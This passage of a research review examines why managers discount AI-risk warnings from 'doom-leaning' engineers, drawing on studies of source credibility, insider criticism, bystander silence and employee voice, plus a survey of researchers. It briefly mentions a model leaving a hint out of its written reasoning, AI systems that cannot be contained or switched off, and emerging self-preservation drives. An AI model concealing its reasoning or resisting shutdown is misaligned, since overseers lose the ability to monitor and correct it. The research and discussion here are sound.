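Marks and colleagues ran the experiment with 97 people and then, with small changes, with another 101. Participants watched each helper judge 20 shapes, then sorted 120 new ones themselves. For each new shape, they chose which of two of the helpers' answers to see and could then change their own. They expected a bonus of up to $7.50 that depended on how well they did. Each helper was on offer half of the time, and a participant with no preference would have picked that helper in about 50% of those cases.

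| Helper | Chosen when on offer, first experiment | Chosen when on offer, second experiment | Rated competence (0–100), first | Rated competence (0–100), second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 66% | 66% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, guessing | 60% | 54% | 69 | 67 |
| Politically opposed, accurate | 48% | 46% | 63 | 62 |
| Politically opposed, guessing | 26% | 36% | 56 | 58 |

In the first experiment, participants preferred the like-minded guesser to the accurate helper with opposed politics. In the second, the difference was in the same direction, but it could be due to chance, since a gap that large would occur about 11% of the time if there were no real preference. In both experiments, participants chose like-minded helpers more often overall and rated the like-minded guesser as better at sorting shapes than the politically opposed helper who was usually right.

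Political agreement raised a helper's competence rating by 9 to 13 points, while greater accuracy raised it by only 4 to 7. The comparison is a little unfair because the helpers differed by 60 points in political agreement and by 30 in accuracy, which made the political difference easier to notice. But the participants had no reason to give political agreement any weight.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate doubts about a source's expertise from doubts about its bias. Expertise is how closely the source's reports follow the truth, and bias is how far they tend to fall on one side of it. A high p(doom) is at most a sign of bias, which a manager could correct for by discounting the engineer's alarm somewhat while still paying attention to how it varies from one model to the next. The participants in the shape experiment instead mistook political disagreement for a sign of poor skill, and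 it makes sense to ignore someone who has no skill.

In both experiments, participants' ratings of competence accounted for only an estimated 40% of their preference for like-minded helpers. The rest of the preference remained when Marks and colleagues compared helpers with the same rating. Perhaps people like hearing from those who think as they do. If so, a manager who came to respect the engineer's technical skill might still go to someone else first.

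In the first experiment, participants who chose to see the answer of the accurate but politically opposed helper switched their own answer 58% of the time when the two differed, compared with 62% for the accurate helper who shared their politics. Politics made a bigger difference between the two helpers who guessed, at 57% for the like-minded one and 42% for the other. An accurate helper's opposing politics therefore mattered more when participants chose whom to ask than when they decided whether to believe the answer.

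Before that stage, participants were asked twelve times which of two helpers was more similar to them, and only those who answered correctly at least eleven times continued. This removed 57 of the 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of the 186 in the second. The results therefore describe people who had noticed who agreed with them and had recently been reminded of it by the test. These conditions are much closer to those in a company where everybody knows each other's views on AI risk than to those in a team whose members rarely discuss it.

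The participants also received feedback after every shape in the learning stage, but it did not remove their bias. One reason may be that people credit others' correct judgments unevenly. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people valued financial assets while watching someone else do the same. They gave that person considerable credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, but hardly any for correct judgments they had disagreed with. Similarly, a manager who doubted an engineer's last warning may remember it as luck if it turns out to be right.

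### The same criticism from insiders and outsiders

Unlike sorting shapes, raising a safety concern often means criticizing what colleagues have built. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), Australians read a script in which someone made either negative or positive comments about Australia. Some readers believed the speaker was Australian, and others believed the speaker was from another country. They tolerated criticism surprisingly well from a fellow Australian but reacted defensively to the same words from a foreigner. University students showed the same pattern when the comments were about students. Psychologists call this difference the intergroup sensitivity effect.

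Listeners could have a sensible reason to be more defensive toward foreign critics of Australia, since foreigners usually know less about the country. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested this by varying how much experience the foreign critic had of Australia. Foreigners who knew the country well met as much defensiveness as those who did not. Inexperience could still count against an Australian critic. An engineer who joined the evaluation team last month may thus meet more defensiveness for being new, while a campaigner outside the company may gain little from having studied it for years.

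Other researchers have found the effect in many settings. Tan's *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (2016) lists studies that defined the group by country, university, course of study or religion, in both individualistic and collectivistic cultures. Two studies in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) extended the finding to race, the first with African American, European American and Latinx students and the second with non-students.

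In her own experiments, Tan created groups with no history by sorting people into those who overestimate and those who underestimate the number of dots on a screen. Participants still took criticism of their group better from a fellow member. Among participants she made to feel excluded or powerless, the effect was stronger in those who saw a sharp boundary between the groups. The other participants showed the effect regardless of how sharp they thought the boundary was. If a label about dots can have this effect, a label such as "doomer" plausibly could too.

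*Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) points out that most of the older studies had too few participants and measured only what people said on questionnaires, where a harsh answer has no consequences for the person giving it. Thürmer and McCrea also measured behaviour. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) summarises five experiments in which 656 people put off their own tasks to argue against outsiders' criticism, and five more in which 787 people paid more to punish an outside critic than an inside one. Two larger studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect. Both were registered reports, for which researchers submit their plans before they collect data, so the effect looks solid.

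### What listeners think the critic wants

If experience does not explain why insiders get a better hearing, their perceived motives might. Hornsey and colleagues found that readers saw criticism from insiders as more legitimate and constructive, and that these impressions accounted for the difference in how they reacted to insiders and outsiders. Hornsey and Imani found that insiders also seemed to want to help more, and that this impression likewise accounted for the difference. In a University of Queensland (2004) news release, Hornsey called it naïve to expect people to judge criticism on its content alone, and attributed their defensiveness to suspicion about the critic's motives.

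On this account, the manager's guess about the engineer's purpose is what hurts the engineer. The manager may accept that the test took place and that the counts are right, but think that the engineer wants to stop the company building AI and is using the test as a respectable way to say so. This differs from suspecting a financial stake, because the engineer would gain nothing personally. It also differs from the Bayesian case for some discount, because someone who wants the company to slow down can still have a very low false-alarm rate.

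The evidence that the critic's perceived motive causes the effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. The researchers randomly assigned the nationality each reader saw, but readers then formed their own opinions of the critic's intentions. Those opinions could be a result of the irritation instead of its cause, because people who dislike a remark often decide afterwards that the speaker meant harm. The University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project*, which Thürmer's publications come from, still lists solid evidence of causality among its goals, and names group protection and the attribution of malicious intentions as candidate motives.

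Thürmer and McCrea's results give some support to two explanations. In their 2021 experiment, they expected only people whose group was criticised to take costly action against an outside critic, but bystanders who belonged to neither group reacted even more strongly. This suggests that people were enforcing a general rule against criticising groups one does not belong to. However, in two of their ten experiments on behaviour, participants who had another way of affirming their group spent less effort arguing with the outsider. That is consistent with a wish to defend the group, and a general rule alone would not obviously explain it.

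Given the bystander result, a company may not be able to solve the problem by finding a neutral manager. A manager who belongs to neither camp may still feel that a person from the "safety crowd" has no right to criticise the product team, and may feel this more strongly than the product team does.

### Which of the two a doom-leaning employee is

The engineer is an employee and shareholder, so on the simplest reading the engineer is an insider and should get a better hearing than a journalist or campaigner with the same evidence. But the manager may instead separate insiders from outsiders by whether they want to ship or stop, in which case the engineer is an outsider despite working at the company.

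In the two studies in *Responses to Within-Group Criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007), participants heard criticism of their group from members who had either kept to one of its norms in the past or broken it. The criticism damaged the norm-breakers' reputations more. Participants reacted this way if they thought the critic had violated the group's expectations and did not really identify with the group. In the first study, only participants who cared a lot about the group judged the two kinds of critic differently.

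The same participants also reacted more defensively to praise from members who had broken the norm. This matters for a company because an all-clear from a colleague who often gives warnings should be especially reassuring. A manager who no longer sees that colleague as part of the team may dismiss the all-clear as well as the warnings.

Whether stating a high p(doom) breaks a norm depends on the company. At a leading AI company, where Jasmine Sun found such fears fairly common, the remark at lunch might well go unnoticed. At a start-up whose founders regard worry about AI as an attack on progress, it could permanently damage the engineer's reputation. Asking to delay a release two weeks before it is due might break a norm at either company, whatever the engineer thinks about extinction.

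According to Tan's review, insiders also lose some or all of their advantage if they seem weakly attached to the group, if they are new to it, if they speak in front of a public audience, or if the group is in open conflict with another. The first condition is especially likely to apply to doom-leaning employees, because thinking that the company's main product might kill everyone raises the question of why they work there. Many have an answer, but their manager may never have asked.

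The audience affects how people respond to criticism from inside their group. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping it in-house*, found that people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group in front of outsiders. This applies to a resigning researcher who posts online, but not to an engineer who emails a manager. Tan also describes an experiment in which students reacted more negatively to an inside critic when they believed other students would see their reaction. A manager might therefore take the engineer's file calmly in private but dismiss it in a meeting.

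The wording of the concern may also matter. Rösler et al. (2021) suggest that people are less defensive when an outsider criticises their competence than when an outsider criticises their morality. "The model leaves the hint out of its reasoning" is about technical work, while "We are gambling with people's lives" accuses colleagues of doing wrong. If an employee is known for making such accusations, colleagues may hear one in that employee's technical remarks too.

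### Speaking against one's own side

If listeners consider why a person is saying something, a speaker should be more persuasive when their side doesn't obviously explain their message. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, gave students the same speech attacking a company for polluting a river. They varied whether the politician who gave it had a background in business or in environmental causes, and whether the audience supported the company or the environment.

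Students found a speech accusing a company of polluting a river less biased and more persuasive when it went against what they expected from the speaker's background or audience. If the speaker was a politician with an environmental record, they could attribute the speech to his background. But if he was a businessman, or was addressing the company's supporters, the most likely remaining explanation was that the company really was polluting the river.

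The paper separates two suspicions that managers could easily confuse. Listeners may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's background has distorted their view of the facts, as when an engineer sincerely overestimates danger. Or they may suspect reporting bias, meaning that the speaker sees the facts clearly but is telling an audience what it wants to hear, as when an engineer exaggerates to impress friends in the safety community. Reporting bias also makes the speaker look insincere. Having a second person read the transcripts would help with an honest distortion, but it would do less to restore a manager's trust in someone they believe is exaggerating for an audience.

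The students' reaction matches the formal models, in which a skeptic's warning moves the manager much further than a warning from somebody who warns often. This reaction puts the people whose warnings are least surprising at a disadvantage. The engineer could have the same 200 questions and the same counts as the company's best-known skeptic and still persuade fewer colleagues. Listeners may also give the surprising speaker too much or too little extra credit, and a skeptic, like anyone else, can misread a transcript.

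### Scientists and managers as listeners

Technical training may not protect engineers from these effects. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) tested advanced graduate students in the sciences, and then practising scientists who were either parapsychologists or skeptics of extrasensory perception. Both groups rated research reports whose results either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. The scientists judged a study to be of higher quality when they agreed with its findings. Among the graduate students, this difference was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

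Koehler varied the findings but not the person who reported them, so his result describes an obstacle separate from any discounting of the speaker. A skeptical manager could think less of the engineer's test because the result is unwelcome, even if the file arrived without a name on it. A doom-leaning reviewer could make the opposite mistake and overlook that the engineer tried only one kind of hint.

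The bias was smaller when the scientists answered specific questions, such as whether the randomisation was adequate, than when they gave a general verdict on quality or relevance. For the engineer's file, asking whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 9 of the 60 cases leaves less room for opinion than asking whether the work is serious. Koehler partly defends the scientists, because somebody with strong evidence that extrasensory perception does not exist is right to suspect an error in a study that seems to find it. This defence holds only to the extent that the earlier belief is well supported, and the engineer's manager may have no such evidence about how often models conceal their reasoning.

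Managers also have reason to resist because they often made the decision that the employee wants to reopen. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) used a field study and two experiments to compare how managers respond to employees who speak up in support of existing practice and those who challenge it. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. They also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening, which helped explain the lower ratings.

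Burris's result would apply as much to a skeptic who asked for a delay as to the engineer, though he did not study camps. An observer who saw a doom-leaning employee's warning fail could easily blame the employee's views when the manager was reacting to being challenged. The views and the challenge could also both count against the employee. Loyalty is close to what Hornsey and Imani measured when they asked whether a critic wanted to help, and a person already suspected of wanting the company to fail starts out seeming less loyal. Nobody appears to have tested the two effects together.

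### Scientists who advocate

Taking a side does not always lower a speaker's credibility. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to an endorsement of a specific policy. Participants found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They found him less credible only when he argued for building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ between the versions.

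This is good evidence against the idea that people stop believing experts as soon as those experts advocate a policy. If it also holds inside companies, the engineer loses little credibility by adding "and I think we should wait" to the test results. The exception suggests that credibility depends more on which policy an expert advocates than on whether they advocate one.

The result from Kotcher and colleagues conflicts with Kahan's less than it appears to, because an average can hide readers' bias. Suppose half of all readers rate a scientist at 80 out of 100 if he takes one side and 40 if he takes the other, and the other half do the reverse. His average is 60 whichever side he takes, although every reader is judging him by his side. An average is also less useful to an employee than to a scientist who addresses the whole country, because a release may depend on one manager's opinion.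 And since Kotcher and colleagues presented a climate scientist talking about the climate in every version, they measured how much credibility he lost by pushing for a policy, not how much he lost by already having a reputation for worry.

### From strangers to colleagues

No published experiment seems to have tested the same warning about AI risk with different speakers, though campaign groups may have tested their messages privately. Recent work on outside critics has covered other subjects. The University of Salzburg project lists a 2025 paper on criticism and aggression among Austrian football supporters and a 2026 paper on people who reject other groups' calls for climate action.

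These participants were in a very different position from the engineer's manager. Australians reading a foreigner's remarks knew only one fact about the speaker, and it was their only clue to the speaker's motives. A manager who has worked with the engineer for two years has seen them stay late to fix a release, or complain about every one. That knowledge should make the label matter less. Tan notes that outsiders met less defensiveness when they said "we" instead of "they", or admitted that their own group had the same problem. A colleague has many more chances than a stranger to show that kind of goodwill.

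Acquaintance could also strengthen the effect. The shape experiment found it in people who had noticed who agreed with them, and colleagues learn one another's opinions long before any of them needs to report a problem. Colleagues also see fewer outcomes than Marks's participants, who found out within seconds whether a helper was right. A manager may wait months to learn whether an engineer's warning was justified, or never find out. Even after two years of working together, the manager can be sure of the engineer's views while having almost no record of the engineer's accuracy.

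The other big difference is that the manager can check the engineer's claim. Participants in the shape experiment had only a helper's answer to go on, and readers of the speech about a polluted river could not test the water. Rerunning the engineer's test should greatly reduce how much the engineer's views count against the concern. But the manager first has to choose whose concerns to check, and the shape experiment suggests that a colleague the manager disagrees with is at the greatest disadvantage at this stage.

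## Studies of why people hold back a warning

All the experiments on listeners begin after somebody has spoken, but an engineer who expects colleagues to dismiss a concern may never report it. Self-censorship means withholding or softening a sincere concern to avoid social or career harm. It is harder to study than a listener's reaction because researchers have to detect something that did not happen. Some have staged emergencies and watched who acted, and others have asked employees what they kept quiet about.

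### The smoke-filled room

Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill out questionnaires in a small room. After a few minutes, the researchers let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Some students were alone. Others sat with two students who knew no more than they did, or with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

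Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups of real students (38%). Of the students sitting with the actors, 10% reported it.

The 38% figure understates how much less likely each student was to act, because any of the three could have made the report. If each had been as likely to report as a student alone, 98% of the groups would have produced at least one report. We would expect a rate of 38% if each student had only a 15% chance of acting, which is close to the result with the actors. With only eight groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 75%, but even 75% is far below 98%.

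*Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), an essay on what the experiment means for AI, quotes the researchers' account of their interviews with the students who stayed. These students said they had decided that the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They did not give the obvious explanation, that they wanted to avoid looking frightened, and almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

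EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three things that Latane and Darley thought could hold people back. Audience inhibition is the fear of embarrassment in front of others. Social influence includes taking other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling that somebody else will deal with the problem.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows that embarrassment can't be the only reason people hold back. Participants heard somebody in another room apparently having a seizure. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 85% of those who thought that only they could hear it went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants and the other listeners could not see one another, so participants had little reason to feel embarrassed and could not see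 whether the others looked calm.

It is often sensible to take other people's calm as evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that the smoke means fire, and assumes that each of the two others would leave 75% of the time in a fire and 10% of the time if it were only steam. If both stay seated, the student will lower the chance of fire to about 7%. But if the other two are also trying to look calm, and each would really leave only 15% of the time in a fire and 2% of the time otherwise, the student should lower it only to about 43%. The student goes wrong by treating a show of calm as an honest opinion. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where a whole group misreads its members' views in this way.

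The same thing could happen if three evaluators had all read transcripts like the engineer's. If they feared looking foolish in front of each other, they would find it easier to message the manager privately than to speak up in a meeting. But privacy would not help if each had concluded from the others' silence that the pattern was normal. The manager would then have to ask each for an opinion separately, before they talked to each other. And if each assumed that someone else had already reported the pattern, the team would need to make one person responsible for reporting.

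### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he used the smoke experiment to explain why so few people were acting on that danger (Yudkowsky, 2017). Artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical AI that could do most tasks at least as well as a person.

Yudkowsky argues that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people leave the building for the alarm and hesitate over the smoke. He thinks this is because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He also thinks people mistake their worry about what others believe for doubt about whether there is a fire.

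He then argues that nothing will do the same for AGI. Whenever an AI does something impressive, people can say that the task was easier than they had thought, and with chess they were largely right. Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, or once their own work stopped feeling so difficult. Yudkowsky thinks neither will happen until AGI has practically arrived. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits until it is respectable to worry about AGI will wait too long.

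Grace, whose group AI Impacts studies the future of AI, accepts that fear of judgment makes people less cautious in public, but she rejects much of the rest of the argument. One of her objections is that alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a smoke alarm also goes off, and the person sitting with actors still doesn't move. The psychologist in the film told Grace that the participants were real but that his team never wrote up the results, so this evidence is anecdotal. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert, diners who could smell the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish their meals.

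She thinks that when alarms do work, it is often for more ordinary reasons: they wake people up, they are painfully loud, and somebody in authority will make a fuss if people stay inside. They also give a cautious person something to point to other than their own nerves. Somebody who searches the house because they smelled something may seem jumpy, but the same search seems sensible if an alarm rang. An alarm can help one person in this way without making everyone agree at once. The engineer's counts can also help, because they are much easier to defend in a meeting than a bad feeling about the model.

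Grace also doubts that people are specifically afraid of looking scared. She lists many acts that feel about as hard as walking out of the smoky room but show no fear, such as wearing a cape in public or being the first to dance. One of her explanations is that people who leave a group are implicitly asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. To tell the two theories apart, she suggests that people could say they were going outside because they were "an unreasonably cautious person". This should make leaving harder if they are afraid of looking scared, but easier if they are afraid that nobody will follow, because they are no longer asking anyone to come. She guesses, from intuition alone, that it would be easier.

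If she is right, the most awkward part of the engineer's message is the request to delay the release, because everyone will see whether the manager agrees. Sending the counts without a recommendation would feel safer but be easier to ignore. Grace writes that people often first mention a worry as a joke, which is also easy to ignore.

She even questions whether the groups made a mistake. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed in their seats were right. People may check too much when they are alone, and embarrassment may usefully restrain those who panic easily. The experiment can't settle this, since nobody was in danger. But the smoke was the same in both cases, so if 75% was a sensible reporting rate for students alone, groups of three should not have been so much less likely to report it.

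Nine years after Yudkowsky's essay, Grace's account of how concern spreads fits events better than his. She expected evidence and discussion to build up while a few brave people spoke early and made it less embarrassing for others to follow. Employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI development in large numbers, although no event had made everyone agree on the danger. Yudkowsky's claim that people need something like a fire alarm before they can speak without shame therefore looks wrong, though he was right that the signs would remain open to argument, and he allowed that talk of AGI might become acceptable shortly before it arrived. The experiment's narrower lesson, that people who notice an ambiguous danger together can each be misled by the others' calm, is better supported. Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect was too large to be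 a fluke.

Grace also points out that once a worry is identified with one side, people on that side can voice it to applause and shrug off mockery from the other side. They may even feel embarrassed if they don't voice it loudly enough. On a mostly doom-leaning team, the engineer may therefore need no courage to send the transcripts, while a skeptical colleague who thinks the test proves very little may keep quiet.

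### What employees keep from their bosses

The students in the smoky room risked brief embarrassment in front of strangers, but employees who speak up have to keep working with the people who hear them. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

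They had kept quiet about fairly ordinary matters. The poor performance of a colleague or boss came up in 37.5% of the interviews, problems with how the organization worked in 35%, and ethical or fairness issues in 20%. Some people could speak about a specific task but not about wider problems in the organization. An engineer like this might report a test result but never say that the company releases its models too quickly.

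Most of the interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason for staying silent | Interviewees who gave it (out of 40) |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 13 |
| Fear of a negative label or image | 12 |
| An organization closed to upward communication | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 9 |
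| Fear of harming somebody else | 8 |
| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

Milliken and colleagues call the fear of a negative label the most common concern because they treat inexperience and a closed organization as background conditions rather than feared outcomes. But only three more people mentioned a label than mentioned retaliation, too few to show which fear is more common among employees in general. The interviewees were also part-time business students who had volunteered for a chance to win a restaurant gift certificate.

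They feared being labeled a "troublemaker", "tattletale" or "complainer", all of which describe someone unpleasant to work with. "Alarmist" differs slightly because it also implies poor judgment. An engineer could be well liked and still have a reputation for raising false alarms.

Milliken and colleagues also suggest how a label might do lasting damage. Once coworkers have labelled someone, they interpret what that person does next in light of the label, so they may hear a plain question from a "troublemaker" as an attempt to cause trouble. They trust the person less and leave them out of discussions. The person then gets less information and help, does worse work, and loses more credibility. The researchers call this part of their account speculative, and they did not follow anyone over time to test it. But fear of such damage can keep employees silent even if the fear is mistaken. One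 woman in finance said it was very hard to get any work done after being labelled "difficult to work with".

Many learned this caution by watching others. One woman had seen people verbally abused for raising concerns about broken promises, and another knew that a colleague's complaint to their boss had had no effect. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Unlike the students in the smoke room, these employees had recognized the problem and often knew that others had too, but they lacked someone willing to tell the boss.

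That difference also shows a weakness of interviews. People can report only the silences they remember and the reasons they are aware of. The students who sat in the smoke did not think they were withholding anything, because they had convinced themselves there was no fire. Similarly, an evaluator who decides that a worrying pattern in transcripts must be normal because nobody else is worried will not mention it to an interviewer years later. Interviews may therefore miss many cases in which people stayed silent because others seemed calm, and overstate the share caused by conscious fear.

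Morrison, See and Pan studied why employees stay silent, using a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. According to a summary by NYU Stern, where two of them taught, employees often held back because they felt they had little power compared with others at work. An engineer could feel powerless because colleagues see them as doom-leaning, but any new hire could feel powerless too.

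Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, often without having tested them in their current job. Employees may believe that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, that a boss will take criticism of a project personally, or that speaking up harms careers. People who hold these beliefs tend to say less, even under a manager who would welcome their concerns.

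The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety concerns. The engineer's concern would be harder to dismiss after ten more tests, but the release is two weeks away. Someone who expects to be called alarmist has even more reason to wait, so the people whose warnings would be doubted most may also wait the longest to give them.

### Climate scientists and undramatic predictions

Fear of seeming alarmist could also make people soften what they say. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that this has happened in climate science. They compared past predictions with later observations and concluded that climate scientists, whom skeptics often accuse of exaggerating, had more often underestimated important effects of warming than overestimated them. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They also discuss cases such as the possible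 collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and suggest that scientists lean towards caution because people in their profession value restraint and distrust emotion.

Their explanation is also plausible for AI researchers, who share many of the same professional values. A scientist who predicts a catastrophe that doesn't come may lose credibility, while one who underestimates a problem can say that the evidence was still incomplete.

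A prediction can also be too low for reasons unrelated to embarrassment. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its sea-level projections because the models of the time could not represent them well. Scientists may have found it comfortable to leave out an alarming number, but they would have had the same technical problem even if they had not been afraid to report one. Reports that need the agreement of many authors also tend to drop the most disputed claims, which can include reassuring ones as well as frightening ones.

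Brysse and colleagues also rely on a list of well-known underestimates, which can't show how common each kind of error is. They acknowledge that scientists sometimes overpredicted. A stronger test would take every prediction from a fixed set of reports and compare the errors in both directions. It would also need the same scientists' private estimates, because a published forecast of two feet of sea-level rise that proved too low could be what they really expected or a reduced version of a private estimate of three.

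The same comparison would help AI companies, which could ask evaluators for confidential estimates of a model's risk before they write their reports, then check whether the reports present the risk as lower than the estimates did.

### Worries that AI researchers share in private

Some AI company employees have told outsiders about concerns that they would not raise publicly. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone's staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The staff published some of the employees' concerns without naming the speakers or their companies.

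One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. Many technical staff privately thought security at the leading labs was too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing valuable technology. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety evaluations.

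Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered blowing the whistle publicly but thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. They reasoned much like the honest adviser in Morris's model, who stays silent in order to be believed next time. But Harris did not say that they were afraid of seeming alarmist. They could instead have expected to lose influence because companies rarely include whistleblowers in later decisions.

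The interviews are therefore good evidence that some staff had serious concerns they did not want to voice publicly, but weak evidence about how staff talk to their managers. Perrigo does not say how many of the 200 worked at AI companies or how many had already complained internally. Worried employees may also have been more willing to talk to Gladstone, and Gladstone chose which of their remarks to publish.

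Evidence that researchers fear looking unserious is more anecdotal. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and getting a high score on a language test that depends on common sense.

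Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists' earlier confidence had been largely a performance, meant to dampen hype and win easy applause. He could be right, but the question was hard, and he gives the panel credit for realizing that. He did not report asking the two quiet researchers why they had said nothing. They might have thought AGI was close, or they might have had nothing to add.

Grace had a similar impression in 2021. She saw people eagerly distancing themselves from overoptimistic predictions about AI, though they were comfortable wondering aloud whether image recognition might be misused. She thought that if such a remark was well received, the speaker could sound a little more alarmed next time. Both writers were already worried about AI, so they may have been quick to read other people's silence as hidden agreement. Their accounts also come from a time when talk of AGI was less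 respectable than it is now. However, Jacob Coxon's claim that executives soften their phrasing in the press suggests some of the pressure remained in 2026.

### Fear of seeming alarmist and other reasons for silence

An employee may stay silent about a dangerous model to protect their reputation, job or shares in the company, or to keep a promise of confidentiality. The silence looks the same from outside whatever the reason, but a company would have to address each reason differently to end it.

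| What the employee fears | Does it apply to a message to a manager? | What would make it easier to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming alarmist | Yes, even if the employee's job is safe | A result that others can check, or a respected colleague who speaks first |
| Losing a job or promotion | Yes | Credible protection from retaliation |
| Losing equity | Mainly if the company can punish critics through their shares | Shares that the company cannot withhold or take back |
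| Breaching confidentiality | Rarely, if the manager already has access to the information | A lawful way to tell a regulator or other outsider |

Confidentiality can explain why the engineer does not post the transcripts online, but it hardly explains why the engineer does not email them to the manager. Equity can keep a person quiet if the company controls the shares, but a shareholder who thinks a bad release would ruin the company also has a financial reason to speak.

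The Gladstone interviews can't separate these fears because anonymity protects people from nearly all of them, including ridicule and being fired. A more informative test would give employees firm protection for their jobs and shares but have them raise concerns under their own names. If many still held back, fear of a label or a belief that nobody would act would become more likely explanations. Milliken and colleagues found both among their interviewees, along with fear of retaliation, so a company that removed only one obstacle might hear little more than before.

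An employee who fears only for their reputation can also soften a warning instead of withholding it. The engineer could write that the transcripts "might be worth a look when someone has time", instead of asking for a delay. The engineer could then claim to have reported the problem, but a busy manager could reasonably leave the file unopened until after the release.

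## Surveys of AI researchers and their disagreements

A manager who discounts a warning because it comes from an engineer who is pessimistic about AI risk assumes that AI researchers divide into camps and that an engineer's camp indicates how reliable their warnings are. Surveys of researchers can test the first assumption but offer only indirect evidence about the second.

### Beliefs that go together

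For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that supported the survey.

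About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Among the 86 who stated their occupation, that would be about 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers, so one or two unusual respondents could noticeably shift either group's average.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field found that their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

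| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
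| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

But these clusters are groups of correlated beliefs, and they don't show that the researchers themselves fall into separate camps. Height and foot size are also correlated, but people don't divide into a tall group and a short one. Field treated two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At that threshold, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

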